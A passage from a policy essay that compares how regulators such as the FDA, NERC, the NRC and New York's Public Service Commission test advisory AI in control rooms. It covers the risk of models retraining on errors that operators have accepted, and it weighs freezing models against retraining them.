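The approach works fairly well for errors that users have accepted, because the FDA expects manufacturers to explain how they establish the right answer for each test case. A biopsy or later diagnosis can show that a clinician and a device were both wrong. But if the right answers come from clinicians who have used the device for years, those answers may contain the device's errors, as outcome records did in the hospital simulations.

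### Operators in North American control rooms

The joint guidance on operational technology from CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partners is more relevant to operator logs than EASA's or the FDA's documents. It recommends testing AI before it affects live equipment, keeping people responsible for safety decisions and providing a safe fallback for when the AI fails. It also warns that staff who depend on AI may lose the skills they need to run a plant without it. The guidance is voluntary and leaves infrastructure owners to set tests and thresholds.

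Its advice on model drift could even make an accepted error harder to see. The usual remedy for falling accuracy is to retrain the model on the latest records. If a plant measures accuracy as agreement with operators, a falling score may be the only sign that they have started to correct the tool or that their own practice is drifting, and retraining could remove that sign.

Grid operators in the United States and much of Canada must also follow standards from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which don't regulate how an advisory model learns. One standard, TOP-001, requires transmission operators to ensure that someone assesses the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes, including what could happen after a failure. This assessment catches an error that leaves a line exposed, even if dispatchers accepted the action that caused it. But like the simulator checks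 on grid tools, it would not detect that dispatchers had stopped using the alternatives to an action, as long as that action was safe each time.

NERC's training standard, PER-005, requires operating companies to train staff for their real-time tasks, and requires some of these companies to use simulation for emergency training. It does not require an exercise in which the decision-support tool gives a wrong recommendation with high confidence, although a company could add one.

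Nuclear regulation comes closest to testing people and machines together. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews control-room designs using a guide called NUREG-0711. Before a new design enters service, its developer has crews run realistic scenarios in a simulator, including some with failed instruments or automation. Federal rules separately require licensed operators to pass an operating test every year.

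Neither rule was written for models that retrain, but the annual test is an obvious place to add a seeded-fault test because the simulator, examiners and schedule already exist. An examiner could give each crew one wrong recommendation and one missing warning, then compare the results across years. The comparison would reveal growing reliance on the system before an accident did, but it would reveal little about a habit that the examiners share.

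### New York's inventory of utility AI

As a first step, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities on 17 September 2026 to list every use of AI within 60 days. According to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, utilities must also disclose their policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with commonly accepted governance frameworks. The commission's definition of AI includes systems that make recommendations, so the order covers advisory tools.

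The 60 days ended in mid-November. According to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026), further reports will follow twice a year and will inform decisions about future regulation. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, described uses such as inspection, mapping and customer service rather than advice to dispatchers.

Connecticut may conduct a similar review. WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general and consumer counsel have asked the utility regulator for one that covers the level of human oversight for each system.

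The New York order requires no test of any model, although people often call it an audit. A utility could list an advisory tool in its inventory, name the operator who oversees it and attach a sound policy without mentioning that the tool learns from that operator's recorded choices. Since utilities will report twice a year, the commission could find this out with little extra work by asking where each tool's training labels come from and whether the log stores the tool's advice alongside the operator's decision. Comparing successive answers would at least show when a tool had started to learn from decisions that its own advice had influenced.

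### What each approach tests

The entries on accepted errors are inferences from the requirements, because none of these regulators has published a test of a control-room model retrained on operators' choices.

| Approach | What someone must or should test | Who does it, and when | Would it reveal an accepted error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Accuracy, robustness and continued compliance | The provider, before release and throughout use; no fixed interval | Only with labels independent of operators |
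| EASA | Data, model performance and human use | The applicant, with review by the authority; before approval, then monitoring | If the specification includes safety outcomes |
| FDA change plans | Each planned modification | The manufacturer, at every update, under a plan the FDA has reviewed | Often, if the reference answers are independent |
| Joint guidance | AI performance, safety and fallback | The infrastructure owner, before use and regularly afterwards | Not reliably |
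| NERC | The grid's present and possible states | The transmission operator, at least every 30 minutes | If it threatens an operating limit |
| NRC | Crews and control-room design, then individual operators | The developer before use; operators every year | If scenarios include wrong advice |
| New York | No model test; an inventory and procedures | Utilities, twice a year | No |

### Whether to freeze a model between approvals

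The case for freezing a model is that test results apply only to the version tested. If the model then changes, the company is assuming that the new version behaves like the one that passed. Freezing also stops errors that operators have accepted from entering the parameters unnoticed. In the simulation by Adam and colleagues, a hospital model frozen in 1997 outperformed one that kept retraining on records it had corrupted.

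The argument against freezing a model is that plants and networks change. A grid gains lines and solar parks, a river changes after a wildfire, and a model fitted to the old conditions gives worse advice every year. The sepsis model that a hospital withdrew during the pandemic had become unsafe without any retraining. Slow approval makes this worse, since engineers may have to leave a known fault in place for months.

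Both arguments are sound, but the first overstates what freezing can do. Freezing keeps operators' current habits out of the next model, but it doesn't stop the current model from influencing operators. In the worked example, the model recommended A in every round, so a frozen model would have given the same advice. A's share still rose to 95% because the operators changed.

For most control rooms, I would keep the model frozen by default and retrain it, under a plan approved in advance, when its performance on independently labelled cases falls or the plant changes. With monthly retraining, errors that operators accepted can enter the model twelve times a year, usually without evidence that it needed an update. However, a team that waits for performance to fall will notice the decline late if it measures too few cases.

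Engineers can make each update easier to judge by running the approved version in the background alongside its replacement. If the two disagree on 3% of 10,000 recorded decisions, reviewers can examine the 300 that retraining would change. Auditors still have to sample the other 9,700, because both versions may have learned the same mistake.
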